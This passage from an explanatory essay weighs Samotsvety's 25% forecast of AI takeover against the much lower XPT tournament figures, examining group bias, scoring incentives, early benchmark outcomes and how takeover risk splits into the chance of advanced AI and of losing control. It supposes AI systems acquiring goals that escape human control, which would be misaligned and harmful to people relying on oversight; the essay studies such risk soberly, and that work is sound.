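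People with little interest in AI risk were also less likely to spend several weekly meetings on it, so the survey may have missed some of the team's sceptics. Sempere has a similar worry, on a larger scale, about who stays to argue. The member list from 2023 and 2024 includes five people who were not among the eleven in 2022, though some may have joined later.

The lower risk figures from the five members outside EA, such as 14% for takeover, seem to be the most direct evidence of group bias. These five also thought TAI slightly more likely than the whole group did, so any bias among the highly engaged members must mainly have affected how dangerous they thought advanced AI would be. Such a bias is quite possible, because most EA discussion of AI is about its dangers.

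Chance could also explain much of the gap. The natural logarithms of the eleven forecasters' odds range from about −3.5 to 2.4. If the answers were roughly normally distributed on that scale, their standard deviation was about 1.8. If the six highly engaged members' pooled forecast were 40%, randomly splitting the eleven into groups of five and six would produce a gap at least as large as the actual gap about one time in five. Even if it were 50%, this would happen about one time in ten.

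The five forecasters behind the 14% weren't entirely outsiders either. Lifland wrote that several had become more involved in EA since joining Samotsvety, and all five belonged to the same team as the other six. Their answers are a reason to move somewhat below 25%, but we can't tell from them how far.

### The case for the tournament's figures

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's posts asked how to reconcile Samotsvety's 25% with the much lower figure from the XPT's superforecasters. The institute gave three reasons to prefer the tournament's forecasts: more people made them, the participants had incentives to be accurate, and those with the best scores gave the lowest risks. It also gave two reasons, which it called guesses, to prefer Samotsvety's: the team's members had probably spent longer thinking about the question and probably knew more about the technology.

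The tournament scored long-range forecasts by how well people predicted other participants' answers, which weakened the incentive to be accurate. Participants who scored well gave lower probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the 16 best-scoring superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the five best-scoring AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts.

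Hadshar and the institute acknowledge that the superforecasters' higher scores might not reflect better judgement about the future. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are more accurate on questions about 2100.

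Samotsvety's extra reading also doesn't settle how much weight its forecasts deserve. The superforecasters on Good Judgment's panel worked through Carlsmith's report too, and they still gave much lower estimates. Time spent on the subject may explain why Samotsvety's estimates differ from a casual Metaculus forecaster's, but not why they differ from the panel's.

The people behind these figures also overlap. Molly Hickman, one of the eleven Samotsvety forecasters, was a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute and worked on the analysis of the XPT's AI results. Juan Cambeiro was both a superforecaster and an analyst for Metaculus. Hickman's role shows that Samotsvety and the institute belong to the same small community of forecasters. It is no reason to distrust the XPT's figures, because analysing the data doesn't change what participants answered.

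### The first XPT results

By mid-2025, outcomes were available for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
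| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by much more. The four results aren't independent, because they all came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they are about three times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65.

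Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. In these examples, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them more accurate on carbon capture and less accurate on AI.

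Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecasts were much more accurate than typical individual ones, which supports Samotsvety's decision to publish pooled figures. But even the pooled XPT forecasts didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

The institute also found that participants' short-range accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk. This weakens any argument that good forecasters give low estimates, and equally any argument that a strong record supports Samotsvety's high ones. However, the accuracy scores covered subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, so they don't test whether the people who understood AI progress best were more worried about AI.

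Samotsvety has no score as a team on these questions. In January 2023, it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, using its Turing test definition. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and the AI experts gave 9%. The forecasts for 2100 are much closer, at 81% for Samotsvety and 75% for the superforecasters. The questions define AGI differently, but the two groups seem to have disagreed much more about how soon AGI would arrive than about whether it would arrive this century. AI progress since then makes the 1% forecast look far too low.

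### Why being right about AI progress isn't enough

A forecast of takeover combines two judgements:

*P*(takeover) = *P*(advanced AI) × *P*(takeover if there is advanced AI)

Results on mathematics tests mainly help in judging forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Samotsvety and the XPT's superforecasters give very different probabilities of catastrophe even when both assume that advanced AI arrives, so correcting the superforecasters' dates would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

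The XPT results are some reason to trust superforecasters less on how hard AI systems will be to control, since forecasters who misjudged what language models could learn may misjudge this too. But whether people keep control also depends on what goals the systems acquire, how carefully companies use them and how governments respond to accidents, so a forecaster could underestimate the systems and still be right that people will keep control of them.

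None of the 38 questions tested this, and a few more years without a catastrophe won't test it much either. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, and the AI experts put it at 0.35%. The superforecasters therefore gave a 99.99% chance that no such catastrophe would happen, and the experts gave 99.65%. If none happens, that will favor the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only about 1.003.
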